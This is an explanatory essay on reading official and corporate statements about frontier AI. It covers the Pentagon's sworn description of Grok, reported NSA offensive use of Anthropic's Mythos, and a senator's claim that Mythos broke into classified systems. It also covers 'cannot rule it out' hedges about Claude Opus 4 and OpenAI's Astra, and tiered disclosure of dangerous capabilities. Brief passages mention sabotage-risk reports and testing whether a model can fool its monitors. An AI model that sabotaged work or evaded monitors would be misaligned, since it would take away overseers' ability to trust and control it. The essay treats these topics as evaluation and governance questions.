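Stanley also had a reason to emphasise Grok, because the case for dismissal was stronger if Grok seemed indispensable. He argued that the Pentagon would be less able to carry out its mission if the lawsuit hindered xAI. The NAACP called the filing an attempt to take power from communities, courts and Congress, and said the Justice Department had never disputed the pollution. A sworn statement is good evidence that a claim was not invented, but weaker evidence that its emphasis is fair, because a witness can truthfully describe one contributor to a success and leave out the others.

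Grossman's apple-seller argument implies that Stanley would make the strongest claim for Grok that he truthfully could. If Grok had selected the 2,000 targets, saying so would have helped him far more than a phrase about workflows, so the vaguer wording is some evidence that Grok did less than that. The evidence is weak because the details may be classified, and because saying that a chatbot chose the targets would have caused the Pentagon other problems.

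### Did naming Grok make silence about Claude informative?

In March, Central Command had declined to name any tools. According to IBTimes UK, Stanley's declaration was the first time an administration official openly acknowledged that the government had used Musk's technology in the Iranian airstrikes. Once officials have confirmed one model, some people might take their silence about Claude to mean that the Pentagon had not used it after all, and others that it had and was embarrassed to say so.

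Neither conclusion follows from the declaration. Stanley was supporting a motion about xAI's electricity supply, so he had no reason to discuss Claude whether or not the military had used it. A reader who was 90% sure that the military had used Claude would still be 89.8% sure after seeing the omission, if such a declaration would omit Claude 98% of the time when the military had used it and always when it had not.

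Even if every report about Claude was true, the government had reason to avoid the subject. It was defending its decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and officially saying that Claude had been central to a war would have been awkward for that defence. By June the Pentagon was turning to other suppliers, so Claude's role in March may also have seemed irrelevant to an argument about the Pentagon's future needs.

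The Decoder's *DOJ invokes national security to defend xAI's unpermitted gas turbines* reports that Stanley described Grok as one of four AI models supporting critical operations on classified networks. In IBTimes UK's version, four models can support national security work and three of them are fit for critical operations in highly classified settings. Grok was not the only model available in either version, so it is less safe to credit Grok with everything Maven did.

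The Pentagon's silence about Claude would be more informative if a reporter asked about several models and the Pentagon confirmed some but declined to discuss others. Even then, a listener would need to know why it confirmed those models. Stanley's declaration suggests that officials may name a model when doing so helps the government in court. If so, a refusal to name Claude might mean only that naming it would not help.

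If Grok was among the tools Hawkins declined to name, the government named it three months later in a declaration filed publicly in court. Officials may have had a good reason for secrecy in the first week of the war, and that reason may no longer have applied in June. Still, listeners should be slower to assume that the next refusal to name a model protects something vital.

### The NSA and Mythos

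The NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and hacks foreign networks, was using Anthropic's Mythos model "for offensive cyber operations", according to a Financial Times report relayed by TechSpot. Anthropic had offered Mythos only to selected organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The report said Anthropic had placed about half a dozen engineers inside the NSA to guide the agency's use of the model and adapt it to particular tasks. The NSA declined to confirm or deny the report, and Anthropic did not comment.

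The NSA's reply adds almost nothing to the Financial Times' report, because the agency refuses hundreds of information requests a year in similar terms and nobody would expect it to discuss a live operation against another country. The belief that it uses Mythos for hacking is based on the newspaper's sources and on what the agency is known to do. Semafor was suitably cautious, writing that the NSA was "reportedly" using Mythos for hacking and "apparently" doing so for offensive purposes.

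The phrase "offensive cyber operations" also covers several activities. Engineers might be adapting a model for later use, looking for flaws that an attacker could exploit, or helping with an attack already under way. TechSpot says it was unclear whether Anthropic's staff were helping with live operations or whether the NSA was using Mythos in active campaigns. One person close to the arrangement told the Financial Times that the model would be useful for getting into networks in countries such as China and Iran. This is a weaker claim than saying the model had been used to do so.

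Later reporting strengthened only part of the story. On 24 June, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* that parts of the agency had lost access to the model, which implies that they previously had it. But access alone doesn't establish that the NSA was attacking anyone, because an agency can use such a model to find weaknesses in its own networks.

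### A senator's account of Mythos

A claim about defensive testing caused much more alarm. At a hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued for compulsory testing of advanced AI models before release. He said General Joshua Rudd, who leads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, had told him that Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks.

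The Economist quoted the senator's remark accurately. Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened* describes how social media users then shortened it to "NSA confirms a breach". This turned the senator's account of a conversation into a statement by the agency, and turned "broke into", which could describe a test, into a hostile intrusion.

Even careful retellings left the scale unclear. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* noted that no government agency had publicly confirmed the claim. Its headline repeats Warner's "almost all", but its text says that Mythos had penetrated nearly every classified system "it was tested against". If Mythos was tested against ten systems and broke into nine, the text would be accurate even though the headline could be far from true.

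Shashank Joshi, who wrote the Economist article, tried to correct the impression on X, writing, "It would be a mistake to read that literally, I think." He added that the result "surely" depended on using Mythos with other tools under very particular conditions, and that he should have included caveats. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* pointed out that there was no official NSA statement, only a senator describing what a general had told him.

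The correction is right about who said what, but it also contains inferences. Joshi's caveats are an informed journalist's judgment, as his "I think" and "surely" show. IBTimes UK states that the break-ins took place during a red-team exercise, in which an organisation tests its defences by simulating an attack, but it doesn't name an official who said so. Straight Arrow gives the same explanation and credits it to the International Business Times. The explanation fits Warner's argument for more testing and is much more likely than an unannounced breach of most classified networks. Still, the NSA has not said what its testing found, so the details of the exercise are no more official than Warner's original claim.

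American courts would probably not treat Warner's remark as the NSA's own acknowledgement, since they have held that Congress cannot acknowledge a secret on the CIA's behalf. Stanley's declaration has stronger standing because he spoke under oath about his own department. Both men used a striking claim to argue for something else, and the most widely shared version of each claim left out its qualifications. Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, told Straight Arrow that definite and dramatic claims are more likely to provoke emotion. She said clarifications like Joshi's rarely reach as many people as the original claim.

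### An outage in November

In a more recent case, officials chose to explain. On 17 November, the NSA kept most staff away from its campus after an outage on its classified network. The outage was one of seven major American outages in six days, according to The Indian Express' *US security communications network goes down, 'code orange' issued*, so people had some reason to suspect an attack. The NSA said only that the disruption had occurred during scheduled maintenance and that its most important systems were still working.

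Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, went further, saying that the outage followed an attempt to install a patch for serious flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. Researchers had exploited those flaws with the help of AI tools. He added that there was no sign of a cyberattack in this or the other recent outages.

Clayton's answer replaced an alarming guess with a specific, fairly ordinary cause. If officials refuse to discuss the cause of a future outage, people will compare that refusal with November, when officials were willing to rule out an attack.

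## What does "we cannot rule it out" tell the reader?

AI developers can seldom be definite about whether a model has a dangerous capability, so they now most often say that they "cannot rule it out". Read literally, this excludes almost nothing, because it is true whether the model has a 2% or a 98% chance of being over a capability threshold.

A developer might say "we cannot rule it out" because its test results came close to the threshold, because the tests were too weak to tell, or because it chose caution for some other reason, such as wanting to try out new safeguards before it needs them. Results close to the threshold are a reason to think that the model may be dangerous, while a weak test gives little evidence either way. A cautious choice is no evidence of danger if the developer would have made it whatever the tests showed.

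When a company says "we cannot rule it out", it usually also gives the model a precautionary classification. That classification determines which safeguards the company will apply, but it doesn't establish what the model can do. Press reports often omit this distinction.

### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of safeguards against misuse and theft. They are meant for models that can significantly help people with basic scientific training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that the company had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them. Its policy required the safeguards for any model it had not found to be sufficiently far below that capability threshold, so it had to apply them while it was still unsure.

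The introduction to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives three reasons for the hedge. First, Opus 4 did clearly better than the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some weapons-related tests, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tested before. Second, Anthropic wrote that such tests are inherently difficult and that a model's status takes longer to determine as it nears a threshold. Third, after launching Sonnet 3.7, the company had decided to put its next most advanced model under stronger protection even if it had not established that this was necessary, because it wanted to be prepared and to start improving the safeguards through use.

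Anthropic planned to apply the safeguards anyway, so they are poor evidence about Opus 4. The test results Anthropic published in the model's system card are better evidence.

In the most elaborate test, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group used only the internet, and the others also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. The internet-only group averaged 25% and the group with Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, which Anthropic reported as an uplift of 2.53 times.

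Anthropic considered an uplift of up to 2.8 times acceptable and considered 5 times or more a significant additional risk. Opus 4's uplift was 2.53 times, which is within the acceptable range but close to its limit. The uplift would have been 2.8 times if the internet-only group had averaged 22.5% instead of 25%, and that difference is much smaller than the published margin of 13 points on each average. With so few participants, Anthropic had good reason not to treat the result as a pass.

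The same trial could hardly have shown that the model was dangerous. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, point out that five times a baseline of 25% is 125%. If scores cannot exceed 100%, the largest possible uplift over that baseline is 4 times. A bad result would then have fallen between Anthropic's two thresholds, where Anthropic could say only "we cannot rule it out". *Claude 4 You*, a review of the system card, raises the same objection and quotes a reply conceding that the metric is "a bit weird in the way it caps out". According to the reply, Anthropic also measures uplift in several other ways.

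The table compares Opus 4 with Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released on the same day without the stronger safeguards.

| Test | Anthropic's lines | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning a biological weapon | Acceptable up to 2.8 times, significant risk from 5 times | 2.53 times | 1.70 times |
| Long virology task 1 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% | 55% |
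| Long virology task 2 | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 72% | 63.5% |
| Questions on biological weapons | Matches or beats experts on more than 80% of 33 questions | 17 of 33 | 17 of 33 |
| Designing virus DNA that passes suppliers' safety screening | A complete design that evades several screening methods | Not reached | Not reached |

Opus 4 crossed the danger line on one virology task but scored far from it on the knowledge questions, although Anthropic considered the grading of those questions unreliable. Sonnet 4 scored between the two lines on both virology tasks, yet Anthropic concluded that it was below the threshold. Anthropic based "cannot rule out" on its overall judgment of the tests and of reports from experts who had tried to misuse the models, rather than on any single score.

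Ho and Berg, writing from outside Anthropic, reached a similar conclusion. They did not think existing tests gave strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to make biological weapons. They argued that a low score is reassuring but a high one is ambiguous, because the tests mostly leave out hands-on laboratory skill and access to equipment. They still thought Anthropic's precaution was largely justified, because the tests did show that the danger was plausible.

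TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* explained that Opus 4 "hasn't technically passed" the threshold. Perrigo's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* began with the possibility that new models might help terrorists engineer a pandemic. Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, raised that possibility, saying "our modeling suggests that this might be possible". Later in the article, he added that the company was not claiming to know that the model was risky, only that it was "close enough that we can't rule it out". Someone who read only the opening would have thought Anthropic was making a stronger claim than it was.

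Whether a model has reached a threshold or is only being treated as if it had can also decide whether a promise is due. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* says that in 2023 the company promised to define its next level, ASL-4, by the time it reached ASL-3. The post complains that Anthropic had not publicly done so despite treating Opus 4 as an ASL-3 model. A company spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a later revision had changed how the levels worked. Had the 2023 promise still applied, a hedge about the model's capability would have left it unclear whether Anthropic owed the definition yet.

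A developer can have similar doubts when it concludes that a model has not crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its threshold for automating AI research. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was becoming "increasingly difficult" and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those assessments alone, it had committed to publishing reports on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the policy Anthropic adopted that month puts less emphasis on deciding whether a model crosses a threshold and more on an overall assessment of risk.

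### OpenAI's four statements about Astra

OpenAI has used precautionary classifications in both biology and cybersecurity. It treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology at its launch in July 2025, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It treated GPT-5 as High in biology too the next month. In cybersecurity, Digital Watch's *OpenAI outlines safeguards as AI cyber capabilities advance* reports that the success rate of OpenAI's models in hacking competitions rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex became the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution and without definitive evidence.

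"Treated as" is accurate, but it is easy to shorten to "is". A reader who sees the same classification on several models in a row may also forget that it began as a precaution.

OpenAI took 25 days to move from saying that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra to reporting a finding. It made the first statement on 7 August 2026, having reached that conclusion the night before from evaluations run over the previous few days. It cited "strong enough performance" and expert assessments, which suggests that Astra fell just short of the threshold, and added that testing was still under way. But it named no test and gave no score, so nobody outside OpenAI could tell how close Astra was. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, referred to "preliminary evidence" that Astra "may meet" the threshold. That sounds a little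 stronger than "cannot rule out", because it refers to evidence for the capability and not just a failure to exclude it.

On 1 September OpenAI wrote that it now believed Astra met the threshold, and this time it described the tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second version from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Astra took control of the target much more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Together with the attacks on a hardened browser and operating system, this is far better evidence than the August post contained. However, the threshold requires a model to find and exploit flaws in "many" hardened systems,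 and OpenAI published only a few examples, so readers still have to take its word that Astra can do this in many.

By the launch on 3 September, OpenAI no longer hedged, and its *Safety overview* (2026) called Astra the company's first model to reach the Critical level.

News reports blurred these stages. The August statement came out in several versions:

- Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) kept OpenAI's wording and put "potential" in the headline.
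- SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals upcoming Astra model may possess 'critical’ hacking capabilities* (2026) turned a failure to exclude something into a positive possibility.
- Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quoted the hedge correctly but called it "a designation", a step OpenAI did not take until September.
- Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*, has the hedge in the article's summary but not in its headline.
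- Business Standard's *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, a Reuters report, attributed the concern partly to "outside expert assessments". OpenAI had written only "expert assessments", which could have come from its own staff.
- Techlusive's *OpenAI warns upcoming Astra AI model could pose a critical cybersecurity threat* (2026) lost its way in the double negative, writing that OpenAI "declined to say it can no longer exclude the possibility".

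ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Flags Possibly 'Critical' Cybersecurity Capabilities Of Its Upcoming AI Model Astra* (2026) gave the clearest version, explaining that OpenAI was "no longer confident" that the model was below the company's highest category. OpenAI could have written this itself. From this wording, readers learn that OpenAI had been confident the model was below that category and had become less so.

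In September, the common mistake was to write "risk" instead of "capability". Axios reported that Astra represented a "critical" cybersecurity risk under OpenAI's framework, while Fortune (2026) used the term "capability threshold". Under the framework, OpenAI judges the likelihood of severe harm separately, after taking its safeguards into account. OpenAI claimed that Astra had a Critical capability and that the safeguards reduced the resulting risk enough to release it. That claim can be doubted, but a reader who sees only "critical risk" will not know that OpenAI made it.

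### How people read words for probabilities

Intelligence agencies have had this problem for much longer. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to write it, told a State Department official that he had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant by it, and their answers ranged from a 20% to an 80% chance.

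In his 1964 essay *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent proposed giving each term a number. "Almost certain" would mean about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin on either side. He wanted analysts to use "possible" only when they could not estimate the odds, and objected to strengthening it with words like "serious". By that standard, a developer could properly write "we cannot rule it out" if its tests were uninformative, but not if its model had just succeeded at most of them.

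Readers can misread probability terms even when a report defines them. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines "very likely" as a probability above 90% and "very unlikely" as one below 10%. In 2009 the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues asked 223 people to read sentences from an IPCC report and say what probabilities they conveyed. People differed widely, and their answers were typically closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Their views on climate change also affected how they read the terms. A later study by Budescu's group found the same tendency towards 50% across 24 countries and 17 languages. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

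Nobody in those studies read a statement about AI, and "cannot rule out" is vaguer than any term on the IPCC's scale. If readers treat it the same way, they will overestimate a danger the developer considers remote and underestimate one it considers nearly certain.

Even a reader who takes the phrase literally needs to know how sure a developer must be before it rules something out. If a company must be 99% sure that a model is below a threshold, "we cannot rule it out" means there is more than a 1% chance that the model has crossed it. If the company only needs to be 80% sure, the phrase means the chance is above 20%. A more careful company will therefore also use the phrase for less dangerous models.

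Developers rarely say how much risk they would accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' safety frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance, and thresholds often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable definition. These scores measure what companies have promised in writing, and a company may be more careful in practice than its framework requires.

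### Who publishes enough to check?

Only a developer that tests its models can honestly report that a test was inconclusive. The companies that hedge in public are therefore mostly the ones that publish the most, and their hedging does not show that their models are the most dangerous.

Ho and Berg counted ten biological-risk evaluations in the report on Opus 4 and four in the one on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Google DeepMind's and Meta's reports were even less thorough. Ho and Berg found no information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had run such evaluations. Of the seven developers in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (July 2025), only Anthropic had reported a controlled trial of how much its current model helped people.

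xAI had begun publishing biology results by November, but the Future of Life Institute still found large gaps in other fields. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported testing whether their models could automate AI research. Companies also label their biology results differently. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High, while Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below even its early-warning mark.

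These labels are hard to compare, because each company uses its own tests and thresholds. Ho and Berg considered o4-mini broadly as capable as Opus 4, but nobody knew how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's weapon-planning trial. When one model gets a warning and another doesn't, it can be because the first company tested more thoroughly.

Readers still have to take much on trust, even in the fullest reports. Anthropic did not publish the grading rubric for its trial or some of its thresholds and results in this field, though it gave its complete assessment to its outside testing partners. Ho and Berg accepted that some of this secrecy probably keeps useful information from attackers. They doubted that this was the only reason for it, since developers also leave out harmless details, such as the range of possible scores. They would trust tests by outside bodies more, because a developer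 that finds a danger has to do more safety work.

### Is the warning an advertisement?

A developer may also have a reason to exaggerate. Warning regulators that a model may be too good at hacking can also help sell it to customers and investors. Critics have accused OpenAI of exaggerating since 2019, when it at first withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse. It released the model nine months later, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. Critics could make the same accusation about the August statement on Astra. According to Business Standard, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on X that the company was working to make the model generally available.

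If the charge is right, a warning is weaker evidence of danger. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is near or over a threshold, and developers issue a warning for 90% of such models. If they also warn about 10% of models that are well below the threshold, a warning raises the listener's estimate to 69%. If they warn about 60% of those models because they like the publicity, it raises the estimate only to 27%.

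Developers reply that warnings delay their work and disrupt legitimate use. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, paused internal work that did not meet its new security rules, and expected the extra safeguards to interrupt some legitimate work. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that the company's biology filters include a safety margin, which blocks requests that are very likely harmless. When Anthropic was preparing the safeguards for Opus 4, Kaplan told Perrigo, "We really don't want to impact customers."

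This reply works only for sacrifices that a company with a harmless model would refuse to make. A short delay might not qualify, since it can make customers more eager. The reason for the sacrifice also matters. OpenAI paused training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, so the pause is weak evidence that the company believed its own warning about Astra. Stopping internal work on Astra is better evidence.

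A company's record of clearing models is more useful, because a company that issued warnings as advertising would have little reason to announce that a product is not dangerous. Anthropic hedged about Opus 4 and cleared Sonnet 4 in the same system card. OpenAI assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High but not Critical, and repeated this in the post where it raised the alarm about Astra.

A sincere hedge should also lead to more testing and eventually to an answer. OpenAI gave an answer about Astra within a month. Anthropic said in 2025 that it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might remove the safeguards if the model proved to be below the threshold. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* still describes the decision to use them as precautionary. If a company kept issuing hedges and never resolved any, they would look much more like advertising.

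The published numbers matter most because outsiders can challenge them. Critics found the flaw in Anthropic's 5-times threshold because the company had published it. OpenAI gave no comparable number in August, so sceptics could reasonably wait for the September results.

On this evidence, neither warning looks like mere advertising. The results for Opus 4 were ambiguous, and OpenAI's later tests of Astra supported its earlier concern. But both sets of results come mainly from the companies themselves, and a sincere warning can still be good publicity.

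### A hedge rewritten

Anthropic's short form for Opus 4 was that it could not rule out the need for ASL-3. Here is a version that a reader could use:

> As of 22 May 2025, we do not know whether Claude Opus 4 can significantly help a person with basic scientific training make a biological weapon. In our main trial, people who planned such a weapon with the model's help scored 63% and people who had only the internet scored 25%, an uplift of 2.5 times. We consider up to 2.8 times acceptable, but the groups had only eight to ten members, so we do not count this as a pass. Every participant made at least one critical error. The model scored above our danger line on one long virology task and just under it on another. We tested written work, not laboratory skill, and we ran no chemical weapons tests of our own. We put the chance that the model is over our threshold at between 15% and 40%. We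 decided to use stronger safeguards before we had these results. We will report again within six months.

The probability and the six-month deadline are invented, since Anthropic published neither. Everything else comes from its system card and its report on the safeguards, so the longer statement would have told an attacker nothing new. It separates the near miss from the limits of the tests and from the earlier decision to be cautious. It also commits the company to claims that could prove wrong, which may be one reason developers prefer the shorter version.

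## Which facts should be disclosed, to whom, and when?

The rewritten statement about Opus 4 revealed little new information, because Anthropic had already published nearly everything in it. It is harder to decide whether to disclose facts that nobody outside the company knows yet. Disclosing such a fact can give people time to prepare, let outsiders check the company's conclusions, and help governments base policy on the models that actually exist, but it can also help an attacker or a rival. A developer can often get most of the benefit at less risk through tiered disclosure, which gives the public, regulators and vetted experts different levels of detail.

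### What a true statement can give away

*Information Hazards* (2011), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, names several kinds of hazard. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea that is dangerous even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to something that is already public. For example, in a 1999 memo later found on an al-Qaeda computer in Kabul, Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that the group had noticed the potential of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies repeatedly expressed concern about how easy these weapons were to make.

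A developer's announcement can create any of these hazards. Working exploit code is a data hazard, and the news that a language model can break into a hardened browser is an idea hazard. A system card could create an attention hazard by naming the textbook technique that amateur weapon-makers most often overlook.

Merely knowing that something works can help people copy it. In August 1945 Britain was holding ten German nuclear scientists at Farm Hall, a country house fitted with hidden microphones. When they heard about Hiroshima, Werner Heisenberg at first doubted that the bomb was atomic. Eight days later he gave the others a largely correct lecture on how it worked. From the news, he knew that such a bomb was possible and roughly how powerful it was, but not how to design one. Historians still argue about how much he had worked out earlier, and few people were as well prepared to use the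 hint.

News of a success also changes which projects are worth paying for. Suppose a rival could spend $300 million trying to develop a capability that would be worth $1 billion to it. If it thinks it has a 20% chance of succeeding, the expected return is $200 million, so it doesn't try. After learning that someone else has succeeded, it may put the chance at 80%. The expected return rises to $800 million, even though the rival has learned nothing about the method.

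This effect is large only if the news is surprising. A rival that already thought training a larger model had an 80% chance of producing the capability would have started anyway. A developer therefore reveals less to rivals by announcing a capability that came from general progress than one that came from an unexpected discovery.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders more?

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020), Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe proposed a way to compare how much publication helps attackers and defenders. They ask how likely each group was to get the knowledge anyway, how well each could use it, and whether defenders could find a fix and get people to adopt it. When a researcher publishes a software flaw, the vendor can often write one patch and send it to millions of computers. Shevlane and Dafoe warned AI researchers against copying the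 norms of computer security, because many misuses of AI exploit people and institutions, which are much harder to patch than software.

By this reasoning, developers should be more open about cyber capabilities than biological ones. If a model finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's maintainers can use the details to fix it. If a model finds a way to make a virus more dangerous, a vaccine could take months or years, and the details would help an attacker in the meantime. There is a stronger case for disclosing that the model has this biological skill, because governments and DNA suppliers can then tighten their screening without knowing the design.

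OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019 was an early attempt to act on such worries. OpenAI described the model's design and results in a paper, but in February it released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). It released versions with 355 million in May and 774 million in August, then the full version, with 1.5 billion, in November. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had reproduced GPT-2. That month Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's graduates of Brown University, published their own copy of the largest version, which they said cost about $50,000 in computing.

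Withholding the largest version of GPT-2 kept a comparable model out of public hands for only about six months, but OpenAI used the time to learn how credible people found the model's text. Researchers at Cornell had people rate text from the three larger versions, and the average credibility scores were 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The step to the largest version, which had worried OpenAI most, added little. The lack of strong evidence of misuse suggests that the original fear was exaggerated, but the staged release may also have prevented some misuse.

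### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a capability of its model Claude Mythos Preview but withheld the model itself. Part of this was already known, because Fortune had reported in March on a draft announcement that Anthropic had left in a publicly accessible data store, and the company had confirmed that it was testing the model.

Anthropic published a good deal about Mythos. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that it released detailed benchmark results and reported a large jump in cyber capabilities before any release. It also disclosed that its staff had used Mythos widely in the later stages of development and reported being four times as productive with it on average. Anthropic said in its announcement that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including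 some in every major operating system and browser. One had been present for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

Anthropic described only flaws that maintainers had already repaired, fewer than 1% of those it had found. For some of the others, it published a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from the hash or write a different document that produces the same hash. When Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company had written it by April. Until then, readers have to trust that the document describes a real flaw.

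Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave Mythos to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to some 40 other organisations that maintain important software. Later in April, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws found with the model. The project was meant to provide this kind of head start. Organisations outside it, such as hospitals and water companies, heard the alarming news but had to wait for their suppliers' patches.

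A test by the security company AISLE supports Anthropic's decision to withhold the unrepaired flaws. AISLE gave eight smaller models, some of them freely available, the piece of code from the FreeBSD operating system in which Mythos had found a flaw. All eight spotted it. The test left out the hardest part, which is knowing where to look in a huge body of code. But it suggests that someone who knew which piece of code contained an unrepaired flaw could find the flaw with a much weaker model.

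Restricting access was less reliable. In April, Bloomberg reported that a small group of unauthorised users had reached Mythos through a contractor's access. Some authorised users may not be defenders, since the NSA reportedly used the model for offensive operations.

OpenAI, Anthropic's largest rival, probably learned little from the announcement. Its models had improved rapidly in hacking competitions during 2025, so even before April it had good reason to expect a model like Mythos. Smaller developers and foreign governments may have learned more.

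### Who should be told?

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members itself. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a permanent system in which the government would do more of the choosing. "Dual-use" here means able to do serious harm but possibly also useful to defenders.

One proposal has three roles. Finders, such as developers and independent researchers, report evidence of a dangerous capability. A coordinator inside the US government receives the reports, decides which are important, and passes those to defenders, the agencies and companies that can respond to the danger. The proposal is modeled on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a researcher who finds a software flaw tells the vendor privately and gives it time to write a patch before publishing. Defenders would get as much time as possible before the public learned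 of the capability.

O'Brien and colleagues describe two hypothetical cases. In one, a developer discovers a cyberattack capability in a model before deployment and works with the government to use it to protect critical infrastructure. Glasswing later did something similar without a government coordinator. In the other, improvements to a freely available biology tool make it noticeably better at designing pathogens. The government cannot recall the tool, so it tracks progress in the field and gradually develops countermeasures.

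The system could fail if nobody knows what to report. Many experts O'Brien and colleagues interviewed thought existing definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Companies afraid of being punished for silence might flood the coordinator with trivial reports, while others might withhold reports because they were unsure the law would protect them. The researchers therefore want a common vocabulary and a shared method for ranking reports by urgency. They also want each type of danger to have a lead agency, because no agency was clearly responsible for newer ones such as deception by AI systems. The executive order their proposal built on is no longer in force, so the coordinator would need a new legal basis.

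A government may want to use a capability as well as defend against it. The NSA, for example, does both. If such an agency received the reports first, it might prefer that some flaws stay unfixed. A coordinator should therefore be separate from any agency that conducts attacks.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes sharing different information with different recipients. Only governments would receive details of current and upcoming training runs, including computing power, data and training methods. Governments, independent experts and other developers would all receive test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, descriptions of safeguards, and reports of accidents and near misses. Under a reciprocity rule, developers would have to contribute such information to receive it, which rewards participation and excludes free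 riders.

The two kinds of information overlap, as Kolt and colleagues acknowledge. A new way to make a model follow instructions is a safeguard, but it may also make the model more useful and so be commercially valuable. Under their rule, the companies best able to reproduce a dangerous capability would also learn of it. Telling them is worthwhile if they would otherwise miss the same danger in their own models. If they already test for it, they mostly gain competitive information from early notice.

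Government recipients have to meet conditions too. Kolt and colleagues list secure handling of information, technical competence, the authority to act, and enough independence to act impartially. A regulator that cannot protect exploit code should not hold it, even if the law allows the regulator to request it.

Charnock and colleagues apply tiered disclosure to models that developers use for sensitive work inside the company, such as AI research, safety testing or generating training data. They include models that are also on sale, because selling a model to the public does not make its internal use any less risky. They sort the information into four categories:

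- **Capabilities.** How the internal model relates to the public ones, how it scores on a few tests of AI research and coding, where it is far ahead of public models, and what share of the company's internal computing for running models it receives.
- **Usage.** Which tasks it performs, whether it typically works unsupervised for seconds, minutes, hours or days, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews.
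- **Safety mitigations.** How the company monitors the model, and whether it has tried to make the model fool those monitors.
- **Governance.** Which uses the company forbids, roughly how many employees have access, and what it will do if the model behaves dangerously.

Information in the usage category helps outsiders estimate how much damage an internal accident could do. If a model writes training code for days without review, a fault could spread to its successors. Publishing usage details could reveal working methods, so Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public a broad description and trusted outsiders the details. They make a similar suggestion for computing budgets, because news that a company has moved most of its computing to internal research could push rivals to do the same.

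The table combines these proposals with the earlier points about hazards. It gives rival developers less than Kolt and colleagues would.

| Fact | Public | Government | Vetted testers and defenders | Other developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
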